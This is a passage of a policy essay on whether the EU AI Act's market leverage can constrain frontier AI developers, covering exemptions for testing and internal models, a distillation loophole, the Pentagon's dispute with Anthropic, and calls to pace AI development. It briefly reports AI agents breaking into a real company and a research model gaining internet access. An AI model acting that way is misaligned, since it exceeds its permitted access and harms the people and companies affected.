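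The agent break-ins exposed the limits of this. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's exemption for research and testing covers such incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that hacks a real company is certainly acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the break-ins were unintended.

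Internal use raises a bigger problem. Developers increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones, and may do so for months before selling them, or never sell them. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for serving customers and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, so it is unclear which sentence would prevail for a model that a company runs only in California.

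A developer could exploit this gap without leaving Europe. It might keep its largest model (the "teacher") for its own research and its government, and sell the public a smaller one (the "student") trained on the teacher's answers. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines do not count the computing power used to train the teacher towards the student's total. The student could then stay below the systemic-risk threshold while having many of the teacher's abilities. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would have no clear authority over the teacher.

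A developer worried about the AI race can sell Europe a compliant product and keep the model that matters most for military power outside the rules. This is much better for the developer than refusing to comply, because it keeps the European revenue. If AI does become militarily decisive, market leverage seems more likely to fail this way than through developers leaving Europe.

### The Pentagon rejects a supplier's limits

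The US government has refused to accept limits on AI that an American company proposed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. The label bars a company from defence contracts and can force other contractors to stop using its products in their military work.

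The government relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

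This dispute supports part of the case against market leverage. The Pentagon was prepared to lose one of its best suppliers rather than accept limits on how it used the product. A government that won't accept two restrictions from an American company is unlikely to accept similar ones from the EU. But the Pentagon gave up less than it seemed to, because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. Still, the military seems to have found Claude hard to replace quickly. The Next Web reported that Palantir's Maven system was running Claude during the strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February.

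The court's reasoning might also matter to Europe. If a supplier's power to change a model endangers security, a foreign regulator's power to force a change could look just as dangerous. No court appears to have ruled on that question.

Anthropic's conduct counts against the fourth premise, that a state can make its companies act on its priorities. The company kept its limits and went to court, even though the designation put far more than $200 million at risk. The contract was a small part of its revenue, but many of its business customers also work for the Pentagon.

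Four months after that break, Anthropic obeyed the June order, which prohibited an action and threatened criminal penalties. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted Anthropic to supply a product on particular terms and could only inflict commercial damage. Washington can therefore probably stop a developer from selling in Europe or sending documents to the AI Office. Making a developer abandon safety practices it wants to keep, including those Europe also requires, would be much harder.

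### Developers ask for limits

Some developers are now asking for stricter rules than Europe's. In an open letter on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed the call.

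In November Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, an internal use that the AI Act may not cover. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Slaughter and May, Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The firm thinks that outside testing before release could have more force than the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to the developers.

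David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is plausible because large companies can spread the cost of auditors and lawyers over more revenue than smaller rivals can, and a compulsory wait could help whichever company is ahead when it begins. A national law could also replace differing state laws, and endorsing a bill that Congress has not passed does not oblige a company to do anything.

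But a rule can harm companies even when they support it out of self-interest. A wait of 60 to 90 days would equal about 65 to 97 per cent of the 93-day lead over open-weight models that Raschka measured, and an American law would not make Chinese developers wait. Nothing in the AI Act would burden the companies nearly as much. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI's position is less clear, since its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a group that opposes many state AI laws.

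### Do developers mind rules, or only rules that rivals escape?

Anthropic's record supports the second answer. In February 2026 it dropped its earlier commitments to pause development unilaterally. Nine months later its chief executive asked for compulsory limits on every frontier developer in the country. Critics see this as hypocrisy, and a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". But the company's two positions are consistent if it is willing to slow down only when its competitors must too. Slaughter and May similarly suggests that developers may be calling for testing because competition pushes them all to release models quickly.

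If that is right, developers should find a European rule easier to accept than a promise that binds only themselves, as long as their rivals also want to sell in Europe. DeepSeek's reply to the Italian authority is a small example of a rival that did not want to sell there.

Competition does not fully explain the companies' objections. Meta refused to sign the code although most of its American rivals had signed, and xAI objected to copyright rules that applied equally to everyone. Both seem to have disliked the rules themselves. Amodei's opposition to a general pause suggests that developers would oppose some constraints even if they applied to every company.

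The European rules that developers have obeyed so far have all imposed little burden, requiring documents, tests, labels and answers to letters. The nearest example of a more serious constraint is one that OpenAI imposed on itself. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had paused some of its training for two weeks. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop without collapsing, but they were short, OpenAI chose when to end them, and it kept selling its existing models throughout.

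A long halt ordered by Europe would be different. Suppose again that each month's lead raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. A halt of two to three months that rivals ignored would then have a *d* of four to six points. In the bargaining model's most favourable case for Europe, where a developer loses a full point by losing the European market, *d* could be no higher than 1.06. On those assumptions, the threat of exclusion would be far too weak to make a developer comply, unless the halt also bound its rivals.
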